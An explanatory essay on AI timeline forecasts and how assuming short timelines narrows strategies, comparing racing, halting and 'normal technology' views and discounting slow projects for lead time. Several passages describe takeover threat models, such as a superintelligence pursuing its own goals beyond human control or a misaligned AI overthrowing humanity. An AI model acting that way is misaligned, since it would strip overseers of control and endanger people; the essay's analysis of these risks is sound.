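# How assuming short AI timelines narrows the strategies people consider

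## What AI timelines are and where forecasts stand

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or effect. Governments, companies, charities and researchers use these forecasts to choose what to work on, because a project that needs fifteen years does little good if the AI it prepares for arrives in three. Published forecasts differ by decades. One well-known group of forecasters expects AI to take over the work of AI researchers during 2027. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median answer for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047. Many people who want a particular country or company to develop advanced AI first, and many who want development stopped, plan around the early end of that range.

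### What is supposed to arrive

Forecasters put dates on several different events. One is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) at the policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI similarly, as systems that perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. AGI has no sharp threshold. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord compares it to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can plan sensibly around from below even though they cannot name the step at which they enter it. He thinks it is already debatable whether AI has reached AGI.

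Ord prefers to forecast transformative AI, meaning AI that changes civilisation. His examples are AI that could take over from humanity if its aims were bad, that has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He prefers this milestone because people mostly want their plans to produce results before it, since later results are likely to face heavy disruption. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work, is a later milestone.

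Automated AI research matters to all of these dates, because AI that can do the research can help build its own successor. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group founded by Daniel Kokotajlo, divides this progress into stages. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's later work defines a Superhuman AI Researcher as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. The last stage is "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. It may last months or many years, so a person can expect automated research soon but a slow takeoff afterward.

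Forecasts depend heavily on which event is being forecast, even when the same people make them. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed thousands of AI researchers in 2023. Sarma and colleagues report that the median answer for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to use, it was 2116, 69 years later, though both events might be called "human-level AI". Rewording a question without changing the definition can move answers by another ten to fifteen years. So "AI by 2030" could mean that a company has automated its own laboratory, that most office workers have lost their jobs, or that people can no longer change the course of events, and someone who believes one of these need not believe the others.

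### A spread of probabilities

Even once the event is defined, nobody knows what year it will happen, so a careful forecaster spreads probability over many years. Forecasters commonly summarize this spread with the mode, the median and the 80% interval. The mode is the single most likely year. The median is the year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. The 80% interval runs from the year by which that chance is 10% to the year by which it is 90%.

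Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, as Ord reported it earlier in 2026, shows how far apart these numbers can lie. The mode was 2028. Yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some point after 2050. Ord also cut the forecast up by US presidential term:

| When the AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability |
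|---|---|
| Current term (to January 2029) | 28% |
| Next term (to January 2033) | 35% |
| The term after that (to January 2037) | 13% |
| Later | 24% |

Kokotajlo is among the best-known believers in short AI timelines, yet this forecast put nearly a quarter of the probability more than ten years away. A plan made only for the most likely term would have covered about a third of the probability.

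Most AI timelines have a long right tail, meaning that they spread some probability over many late years. This is partly because the forecast event cannot happen in the past but could be delayed by decades. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project also pointed out that growth in computing power and in the number of researchers slows the further ahead one projects. If AI has not arrived by the early 2030s, each later year brings less progress towards it, so the remaining probability is spread over more years.

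A single year leaves out much of a forecast. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a detailed story of superhuman AI arriving that year, reached a very large audience, and many readers took its title for a firm prediction. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Ord thinks everyone should hold a forecast of roughly this shape. His own forecast for transformative AI has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away. He argues that informed people in too many fields have disagreed for too long for anyone to be confident that one camp is right and the others are wrong. This is a good argument against predicting a narrow range of years, but it helps less in deciding how much weight to give each camp, which depends on how well each has predicted so far.

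### How forecasts moved between 2020 and 2026

Forecasts have mostly moved towards earlier dates. On Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, the average forecast of the time left until AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 over a five-year period. Between 2022 and 2023, the surveyed AI researchers' median forecast for when machines would be better than humans at every task moved 13 years earlier. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant something like ten to twenty years. People now call roughly that range long. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI and a standard example of someone with long timelines, has a median forecast of 2045 for the full automation of remote work.

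Individual forecasts have moved both later and earlier. A few years ago Kokotajlo's median for AI able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs was 2027, and he then moved it later. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that, over about three months, his median for an Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Coding agents, programs that write and run software with little supervision, had improved faster than either man expected. In August the group barely changed its dates. Its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

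That August update also specified that the forecasts would from then on assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it. The medians therefore estimate when AI could arrive without intervention, so they can't be used as evidence that nobody will intervene.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of results. Superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it less. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18. This record is short and covers forecasts of AI capabilities rather than economic transformation, but it is some evidence against treating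 the longest timelines as the most sensible.

### Where forecasts stand at the end of 2026

Opinion shifted abruptly in November, when METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a research group that measures what AI systems can do, and it had close access to Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR notes that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

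In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI now speeds up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model, the most aggressive in the group, gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027. They give AI that dominates top experts a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so the figures Ord reported no longer reflect Kokotajlo's views. The group extrapolated several trends separately and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Its full model, when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gave a median of February 2027. The agreement between these results is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the trends rely on data from one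 company, including staff estimates of their own productivity.

Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026) gives his reasons for drawing back. METR measured the automation of AI research, while people with long timelines mostly doubt the next step, from a superhuman researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything else. METR's evidence does not cover that step, which may require data from fields where data is slow to collect. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic gave its researchers more computing power for experiments, which would explain part of the acceleration without any help from AI.

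Tadepalli's strongest criticism is of the productivity figures. In informal polls, Anthropic staff reported that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even if the speed-up were only sevenfold, Anthropic should sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best models. When OpenAI asked its own researchers about similar trade-offs, their answers implied a speed-up of about 1.3 times. That question compared the newest models with an older one rather than with no AI, so 1.3 is probably too low for the full effect. Even so, the gap between 1.3 and 12 shows that self-reports are weak evidence.

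Other forecasts fall in between. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a somewhat under 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even with no slowdown.

Larger groups have given later dates. When Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts in early 2026, prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power put their central estimates in the 2030s. The most recent large survey of experts, from 2023, had a median of 2047. Part of the gap between that survey and the AI Futures Project comes from the definition, since the survey asked about every task and not only cognitive ones. The survey's age also contributes, since the researchers answered about three years before METR's assessment. Todd found that AI experts underestimated the pace of progress even over the 18 months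 he scored, so 2047 deserves some discount, though twenty years would be a large one.

Some of the earliest predicted dates come from people at AI companies. Ord quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who said in early 2025 that AI comparable to a country of highly intelligent people might come by 2026 or 2027, and would almost certainly come no later than 2030. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project noted that some company researchers it respects expected automated AI research sooner than the group did, though many other researchers expected it later. People at the companies deserve a hearing because they see unreleased systems, but they also work for businesses whose value depends on how soon advanced AI arrives.

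### Three reference dates

Because the year is so uncertain, it helps to pick a few possible dates and consider what the world would look like at each. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), which the group describes as a rough research note, uses three possible dates for the full automation of AI research. It does not address how likely each date is.

| Timeline | Who probably leads | The world at that point | Takeoff |
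|---|---|---|---|
| Short: end of 2027 | A current front-runner in the United States | Much like the start of 2026: limited use of AI in government and in industries other than software, no binding international agreement on transformative AI | Probably fast and driven by software, with little time to use human-level AI on safety problems |
| Medium: end of 2035 | Probably the United States, with a substantial chance of China; today's companies may have fallen behind | A decade's experience with AI at or above the early-2026 level; institutions better able to adopt new systems | Probably slower |
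| Long: end of 2045 | The United States and China about equally likely | AI deep in the economy for years; two more decades of work on safety and strategy | Probably slowest, perhaps with a long period of usable human-level AI labour |

Forethought expects later arrival to go with slower takeoff, for two reasons. First, if each improvement in AI is hard and expensive to make, takeoff starts later and proceeds more slowly. Second, AI can feed back into its own development by improving software, designing better chips or expanding chip production. Software is the fastest of these feedback loops and probably the first that AI will automate, so an early takeoff would probably rely on software, while a late one would depend more on factories.

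Much could change by the middle date, 2035, even though it sounds close. Ord points out that nine years before he wrote, there were no large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. By 2035, he suggests, a burst bubble may have removed today's leading companies, and export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry. Unemployment could be in double digits, and public opinion of AI could be correspondingly negative. Few officials may still listen to people who spent the 2020s warning that transformative AI was imminent.

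## The assumption that opponents share

Advocates of racing want a particular country or company to reach advanced AI first. Advocates of halting want everyone to stop short of superintelligence, at least until developers can show that it is safe. Both camps often start from the statement that advanced AI is coming soon, which usually bundles together four claims:

1. Possibility: people can build superintelligence.
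2. Imminence: they will build it within a few years.
3. Fast takeoff: once AI automates AI research, superintelligence will follow very quickly.
4. Decisive arrival: the first superintelligence, or whoever controls it, will settle the future for everyone else.

A person can hold some of these without the others. Someone might think superintelligence is possible but fifty years away. Someone else might doubt only the fast takeoff. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, lists reasons for this doubt in *My AI Opinions*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten: shortages of computing power might begin to slow progress only after AGI, and human training data may make it easier to improve AI within the human range than beyond it. Takeoff could also be fast without being decisive, if several rivals went through it at about the same time.

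Of the four claims, only imminence is about when advanced AI will arrive. A strategy that rests on the other three would keep its aim if AI arrived later, though its schedule would change.

### Where the two camps agree

*The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, a 2026 conference paper by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, sorts experts' published statements into three doctrines. According to the dominance doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence will gain military and economic superiority that nobody else can resist. According to the extinction doctrine, humanity will lose control of superintelligence and will probably die out or permanently lose power. According to the replacement doctrine, AI will take over much human work but leave the basic structure of the economy and international politics in place.

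The dominance argument depends on a small lead growing into a huge one. Once AI does most AI research, a company's progress depends on the quality of its AI rather than the skill of its staff. The company with the best AI then improves its AI fastest, so its lead keeps widening. Its government uses the AI to develop weapons and defences, such as coordinated drone swarms or cyberattacks that stop an enemy from retaliating. Eventually that government could disable its rivals' forces with little loss to itself, or threaten to, and shut down their AI programmes for good. Some forecasts behind this doctrine put superintelligence as early as 2026 to 2029.

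Amadori and colleagues find that people who expect extinction and people who expect dominance largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become. Both groups also think that nobody could regain control of a superintelligence that pursued its own goals. They disagree about whether researchers will solve alignment, the problem of making an AI act according to its operators' goals, before superintelligence arrives. Those who expect dominance are optimistic that researchers will.

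All four authors work at ControlAI or Conjecture, organisations that campaign for a halt, and the finding suits their campaign. If advocates of racing already accept that superintelligence is near and would be unstoppable, only control is left to argue about. The paper also draws on selected statements rather than a survey, so it can't show how many people hold each doctrine.

The authors acknowledge that individuals don't fit the doctrines neatly either, and they cite Anthropic's Dario Amodei under all three. His writing on export controls supports the dominance doctrine. His estimate of a 10–25% chance of catastrophe, which includes deliberate misuse, appears under extinction. His essay on the benefits of AI appears under replacement, because it describes dramatic progress that leaves the economic and geopolitical order intact. Forecasting rapid progress evidently doesn't commit someone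 to a particular view of its outcome.

Many people who do not want a halt also expect AI to do AI research soon. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, from the Foundation for American Innovation, an American think tank, predicted in February 2026 that within a year or two each leading laboratory's "effective" workforce would start growing from thousands to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, mostly AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic expects that AI able to build its own successors could do enormous good and might also raise the risk of humans losing control.

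Critics of both camps have noticed the resemblance. *Humanity's Gambit*, an essay comparing different accounts of AI, describes how the book *The AI Con* treats predictions of doom and calls for acceleration as fundamentally alike, because both make AI into something godlike. In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objects that the promise of imminent AGI skews many debates about AI's effects on society. AI Now's complaint is partly about the predicted date, whereas *The AI Con* attacks a belief about AI's power, and its objection would apply equally if the date were 2060.

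### The view that AI is a normal technology

The best-known rejection of the shared premise is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform society over decades. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products that use them, and the gradual spread of those products through society. AI does most of its good and harm when people use it, so a jump in its capabilities in the laboratory need not produce a similar jump in its effects. Electricity took about forty years to raise factory productivity substantially, because owners first had to redesign their factories around it.

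Narayanan and Kapoor also think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. They focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, which people get mostly from tools. Since AI is one of those tools, better AI makes its users more capable too. They therefore compare AI acting alone with people using AI, and they expect AI alone to pull far ahead in relatively few real-world tasks. They make two predictions that could prove them wrong. They predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events, and that it will not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

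Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to be slow even if capabilities continue to advance rapidly, and even if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor. They argue that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a better design does not remove them. They concede that recursive self-improvement would make it more likely that their whole thesis is wrong. The essay is easy to mistake for a prediction that AI will stop improving, and interest in it surged in 2025 after OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor called this surge strange in a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology.

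Narayanan took up that possibility in a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). He argued that recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence are separate kinds of progress, and that none implies any of the others. A company could not cure cancer just by automating its research, for example, because clinical trials often need thousands of patients and take 10–15 years. He rejects a race to AGI for a related reason. He thinks existing models could transform the economy once people have spent a couple of decades adapting to them, so the rewards will not go to whichever country reaches a single milestone first.

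This is a good argument against expecting a laboratory result to put everyone out of work within months. It is weaker against the dominance doctrine, which is mainly about weapons. The 2025 essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and only one army would need to adopt a decisive weapon.

### The reply from the authors of *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project replied in mid-2025 with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The group expected AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within two to ten years, and thought the resulting systems would be able to do most of what Narayanan and Kapoor judged AI can't do.

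On adoption, the group argued that Narayanan and Kapoor focused on the most cautious users, such as hospitals and courts, when the most aggressive users would set the pace. In the *AI 2027* scenario, only the AI companies, the government and the military need to adopt AI quickly, so a hospital could wait twenty years without delaying takeoff. The companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models.

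The two sides also disagree about how much real-world experience AI needs. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, because developers could not safely let them learn by crashing. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. If AI learned as efficiently as people do, it would need far less data. The comparison is a little unfair, since a teenager has already spent some sixteen years learning to see and move. But it does show that self-driving cars took so long partly because of how those systems learned, which could change.

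Their exchange about the limits of human ability was less productive. The AI Futures Project saw no reason for the best possible forecasting to match what the best humans now achieve, given that human forecasters have improved since the 1980s. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that they had never meant a fixed human limit, and that better tools, including AI, also raise human performance. They said they and their critics were largely talking past each other, and they declined to answer point by point.

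*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) sets out what Narayanan and Kapoor agreed on with three *AI 2027* authors in person. It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt to new situations, work autonomously and coordinate at least as well as top humans. Both sides thought AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived. They also agreed that if it arrived within a decade, the world would not be normal at all, and Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. At the time, the three *AI 2027* authors' median estimates for when strong AGI would arrive were 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

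Much of their dispute is therefore about whether a company can build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think building it would take a long cycle of use and correction in the real world. METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate somewhat supports the other side, given what Narayanan and Kapoor conceded about self-improvement. But METR measured progress inside an AI company, where their framework most easily allows for fast progress. They could accept the estimate and still expect hospitals, courts and factories to change slowly.

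### Advocates of halting who don't rely on a date

Holly Elmore leads PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite pause on developing the most advanced AI until it is safe to proceed. She argues that a pause works under a wide range of timelines because it doesn't depend on exactly how capable AI has become. In her view, anyone whose plans change with every new forecast has probably chosen a fragile plan. She would rather campaigners talked less about timelines and called their elected representatives more.

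Much of the urgency in her case still depends on short timelines. She also says that the risk of catastrophe has been too high and too close for at least two years, and that AI has basically reached AGI already. If superintelligence were certain to be fifty years away, a pause might still be wise, but campaigners could hardly treat it as this year's priority.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly separate the date from the outcome, regarding the date as a "hard call" and the outcome as an easy one. In the online supplement to their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say that nobody knows when the worrisome sort of AI will be developed. They compare themselves to the physicist Leo Szilard, who warned the United States about nuclear weapons in 1939 but could not have predicted that the first bomb would be ready in six years. They argue that governments should act now because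 the date may stay unclear until it is too late to do anything.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both men work, is more specific in *Why expect smarter-than-human AI to be developed any time soon?* MIRI would not be surprised if superintelligence arrived in two or five years, and would be surprised if it were still more than twenty years away. It is not confident about any particular year, but it expects runaway growth once AI's ability to automate AI research passes some critical threshold. MIRI is therefore much more confident that takeoff will be fast than that it will happen soon.

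Even so, the argument from uncontrollability needs some assumption about time. A *Book Review* on the site GreaterWrong quotes a passage in which the easy call is what happens "if superintelligence gets built anytime soon". The words "anytime soon" matter because alignment researchers might succeed if they had fifty more years. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, identified three questions that the book leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman AI exists. A long period with weaker AI would bear directly on the last question, and probably on the first, since researchers could practise on systems they could still correct.

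A halt can account for this by ending once certain conditions are met rather than on a set date. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably. Its statement, reproduced in DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, mentions no year, so someone could sign it whether they expect superintelligence in 2028 or in 2070.

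### Advocates of racing who expect slow change

David Sacks, who was President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency in August 2025, wants the United States to win the AI race but rejects most of the short-timelines premise. In a post that month, which the blog Marginal Revolution reprinted as *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he argued that predictions of a rapid takeoff had been wrong because the leading models were clustering around similar levels of performance and companies kept overtaking one another. He called AGI overhyped and expected a balance of power among many AI systems and their users instead of a single dominant AGI. Five months later he was still pressing for the race, as Fortune reported in *David Sacks warns America could lose the AI race because of pessimism* (2026).

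Sacks's evidence is weaker than he suggests. Advocates of the fast-takeoff view expect one company to pull away after AI takes over AI research, which had not happened by August 2025. They would also expect close competition before that point. But his position shows that a person can favour racing without believing that the winner takes everything. Amadori and colleagues make the same point about countries, some of which may treat AI as an ordinary technological race and compete only for prosperity.

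The economist Tyler Cowen is similarly enthusiastic about AI but expects even less disruption. The blog New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) relays a description of a talk in which he predicts that AI will raise annual economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks. The extra growth would still matter a great deal to a government in debt, and Cowen calls AI "plan A" for avoiding a fiscal crisis.

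Countries also have a stronger economic reason to compete, which does not depend on a decisive victory. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Mowshowitz summarises another paper and notes that if AI could do most work, a country's economic power would depend heavily on how much AI it could run, much as it now depends on labour. A country could therefore want plenty of computing power even if it expected several rivals to have plenty too.

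The positions compare as follows:

| Position | Is superintelligence possible? | Within a few years? | Fast takeoff? | Does its arrival decide the future? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominance doctrine | Yes | A good chance | Yes | Yes, in favour of whoever builds it first |
| Extinction doctrine | Yes | A strong possibility | Usually yes | Yes, against humanity |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | Perhaps; nobody knows | Likely | Yes, against humanity |
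| Sacks | Doubts a single all-powerful AI | Calls AGI overhyped | No | No |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Not as people usually conceive it | No | Possibly in AI methods, but not in effects on society | No |

The people in the top three rows disagree most bitterly about what to do, but their views are closest on takeoff and on what is at stake, and less close on timelines.

### Which strategies need an early date

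The case for a crash programme to build superintelligence before a rival does depends on all four claims. Without fast takeoff, a lead of a few months would probably stay a lead of a few months. If superintelligence were not imminent, a government might still badly want to be first, but hurrying today's companies would be a poor way to achieve that. If it came in 2045, two decades of investment in factories, energy and education would matter more than this year's best model. Sacks favours ordinary commercial competition, which makes sense without any of the four claims as long as AI is useful.

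The case for banning superintelligence until it is safe rests on the belief that it is possible and that nobody yet knows how to control it. When it might arrive determines how quickly governments would have to agree. The case for a short pause depends much more on timing. Amadori and colleagues recall the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month moratorium on AI experiments to buy time for setting up oversight. Six months is a quarter of the time available if dangerous AI is two years away, but a fortieth if it is twenty years away.

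People can support some measures without agreeing about timelines. In the joint statement in Asterisk, both sides supported independent audits of advanced AI, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. The AI Futures Project has also argued that preparation would be worthwhile even if the crisis were 25 to 200 years away. People now wish that earlier generations had built more nuclear power and prescribed fewer antibiotics, and the group thinks our children would have similar regrets if AI arrived late and we hadn't prepared.

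Belief in an early date affects even people whose aims don't depend on AI arriving early. Elmore has seen people give up promising projects because the benefits might not peak until 2029, then spend months looking for something faster that turns out to be worse. She thinks they are wrong to treat a median forecast as a deadline. A project that peaks in 2029 may do some good before then, and it will deliver its full benefit if AI arrives later than the median.

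## How a deadline removes options

Someone who expects advanced AI within a few years has good reason to prefer fast projects. But people can take that preference too far, and a sense of emergency can also lead them to rule out options that aren't slow.

### Discounting for lead time

The lead time of a strategy is the time between starting it and its having its main effect. Suppose a project has a lead time of L and AI arrives after a time T. The project is worth its full value, V, if it takes effect first, and nothing if AI arrives first. Nobody knows T, so a planner has to multiply the full value by the probability that the project will be in time:

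expected value = V × P(T > L)

Kokotajlo's earlier forecast, divided by US presidential term, put a 28% chance on arrival by January 2029, so a project that takes effect by then keeps 72% of its value. The forecast put another 35% on the next term and 13% on the one after, which leaves 37% for a project due in January 2033 and 24% for one due in January 2037.

| Project takes effect by | Share of its value it keeps | Full value it needs to match the fastest project |
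|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | – |
| January 2033 | 37% | 1.9 times as much |
| January 2037 | 24% | 3 times as much |

The slowest project therefore has to be three times as good as the fastest before a planner should choose it. Slow projects are sometimes that much better because they can grow. In his essay for Forethought, Ord gives the example of Giving What We Can, which he and the philosopher Will MacAskill launched in 2009 to encourage people to donate much of their income. Seventeen years later more than 10,000 people had joined, and Ord puts their combined effect at thousands of times the effect he would have had alone. He chose this example knowing how well it turned out, and most new organisations don't grow like that.

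The discount for each further delay also shrinks as projects get longer, because the forecast has a long right tail. Moving a project's finish date from 2029 to 2033 removes about half of its remaining value, but moving it again to 2037 removes only about a third of what is left. Someone willing to start a seven-year project therefore has less reason than they might think to refuse an eleven-year one.

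Ord also applied the calculation to his own work. He used to think there was no longer time to write another book about the risks facing humanity. A book takes about five years to have a real effect, including planning, getting a book deal, writing, waiting for publication and at least a year for readers to find it. But he gives transformative AI only about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years, so a book keeps 80% of its value. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the lack of time. The same book would keep a little under half its value on Kokotajlo's forecast, which had a median of 2030.

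More generally, Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best option about half the time once they allow for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best, so it can remain the best even after a large discount. His estimate doesn't include leverage, meaning how much good an effort does if AI arrives at a given time. Including it may favour fast projects even more.

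The estimated losses have since grown. On the November forecast by Lifland and colleagues, a project due in January 2028, barely a year away, would keep only 35–65% of its value. If the deadline has a 50% chance of falling before 2028, every project due after that loses half its value, so the ranking among those projects stays the same. The near-term risk therefore favors projects that work in 2027, but it doesn't favor a five-year project over a ten-year one.

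Forecasts can also change before anyone can finish a project, as the AI Futures Project's quarterly revisions show. Someone who redid the calculation every three months and always switched to the option that currently looked best might never complete anything that takes five years. Sarma and colleagues likewise argue that public investment in research and skilled people takes years to mature, so starting and stopping it whenever the estimates change is expensive.

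### Treating a forecast as a fixed date

A planner who replaces the spread of probabilities with a single year will undervalue slow projects and overvalue fast ones. If the planner assumes AI will certainly arrive during 2030, a project keeps all of its value if it takes effect before then and none if it takes effect later. The project due in January 2033 falls from 37% to zero. The project due in January 2029 rises from 72% to 100%, because the planner ignores the chance that AI arrives before that date.

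A large enough benefit can make up for a discount of 76%, but not for one of 100%. A research programme with a one-in-four chance of being ready in time would still be the right choice if it were ten times as good as any other option. A planner who is certain of a 2030 deadline would rule out the same programme without considering how good it is. This is probably the main way in which a deadline removes options that would only have ranked lower if the planner had accounted for uncertainty about the date.

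The way people talk about forecasts makes this mistake easy. In the Forethought essay, Ord points out that if Kokotajlo had summed up his forecast as "4 years", almost everyone would have heard "between 3 and 5 years". His 80% interval was more than twenty years wide. Ord also notes that AI enthusiasts and people worried about AI both talk a great deal about early dates because an early arrival would matter so much. Listeners take them to mean that AI will arrive early, when they mean only that it could.

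People can make the same mistake with a late date. Ord compares a minister who picks the most comfortable forecast to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Someone who assumes a date of 2045 will see little use for emergency plans, even though their advisers may put a substantial chance on a date within the next five years.

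In November 2026, Mowshowitz worried that some people were overreacting to METR's report by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He says a good plan must not assume there will be time after 2027, and must have a fallback if the crucial events come later. These are sensible conditions for the plans of a whole government or movement. But applying the first condition to each project separately would rule out every research programme or institution that takes more than a year to become useful, which would repeat the error of treating 2027 as the baseline. A ten-year project can be part of a good plan as long as somebody else is preparing for superintelligence in 2027.

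### What the formula leaves out

Even with a proper spread of dates, the simple formula undervalues slow projects because it gives them no value if AI arrives first. Ord expects late plans to be disrupted, which is a milder effect. If a project that finishes after AI arrives keeps a quarter of its value, the expected value of the project due in January 2029 is 79% of its full value, and that of the project due in January 2037 is 43%. The slow project then has to be only 1.8 times as good as the fast one to match its expected value, instead of three times as good.

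How much value survives depends on what the planner thinks AI will do. Someone who believes the first superintelligence will settle the future for everyone will put the surviving fraction close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI's effects to spread over decades, would put it close to one. So two people can agree about the date and still disagree about slow options. Advocates of racing and of halting often dismiss these options firmly because many of them believe that superintelligence is near and that its arrival will be decisive.

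The effect of a deadline also depends on which event the planner is timing. Mowshowitz distinguishes the time until an AI system has a particular ability, the time until it affects the physical world, and the time until human decisions can no longer change the outcome, among others. A treaty campaign has to succeed before the last of these. A scheme to retrain office workers stays useful as long as there are jobs to retrain them for. Kokotajlo's figures were for when AI would have a particular ability, so anyone who uses them to judge the retraining scheme assumes that employers will replace their staff as soon as the AI exists.

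People can also shorten a project's lead time. Moving completion from January 2033 to January 2029 raises the share of value the project keeps from 37% to 72%, so a rushed version would be worth doing even if it were only a little more than half as good. An early date therefore often changes an option without removing it, as when a funder replaces a doctoral programme with a six-month course. Sarma and colleagues observe that if the forecasters who expect AGI within one to four years are right, governments would have to radically compress much of their institutional preparation, or events might overtake it entirely. They see this as a reason to hurry. But some preparation can't be compressed in this way. They also note that stronger unemployment insurance and retraining schemes need years of legislative and administrative work, which governments must finish before the jobs disappear.

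The biggest omission in the formula is that the arrival date isn't fixed, since people build AI and could build it more slowly. Some of the best-known forecasters of early arrival are campaigning for such a delay. *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. In the full version, all AI research is also made public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The group presents this scenario as a recommendation, though one plausible enough to aim for.

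A halt could last even longer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes a draft treaty that would hold back superintelligence until developers can build it safely. The treaty sets no date for that, so it might last for decades. The paper lists drawbacks: the United States would give up its lead in AI, inspections might expose sensitive information, and industry and financial markets would bear costs.

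Even a modest chance of a halt makes slow projects more valuable. Suppose that Kokotajlo's figures don't account for any deliberate delay, and that there is a one-in-five chance that governments will agree to a halt in time and keep to it until 2040. The project due in January 2037 would then keep 39% of its value, up from 24%. Advocates of a halt therefore have a particular reason to want slow projects under way. If their campaign succeeds, the world will need trained inspectors, lasting institutions and many years of safety research, and work begun before the halt will be ready sooner. A movement that drops all such work because it expects AI in 2028 is planning only for the case in which its campaign fails. Individual campaigners may still be right to spend all their time on the halt, since the slow work is worth much less without it.

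If a government races to develop AI because it expects AI soon, it makes an early arrival more likely. That reduces the value of every option that takes a long time to work, including the government's own.

### How a sense of threat narrows choices

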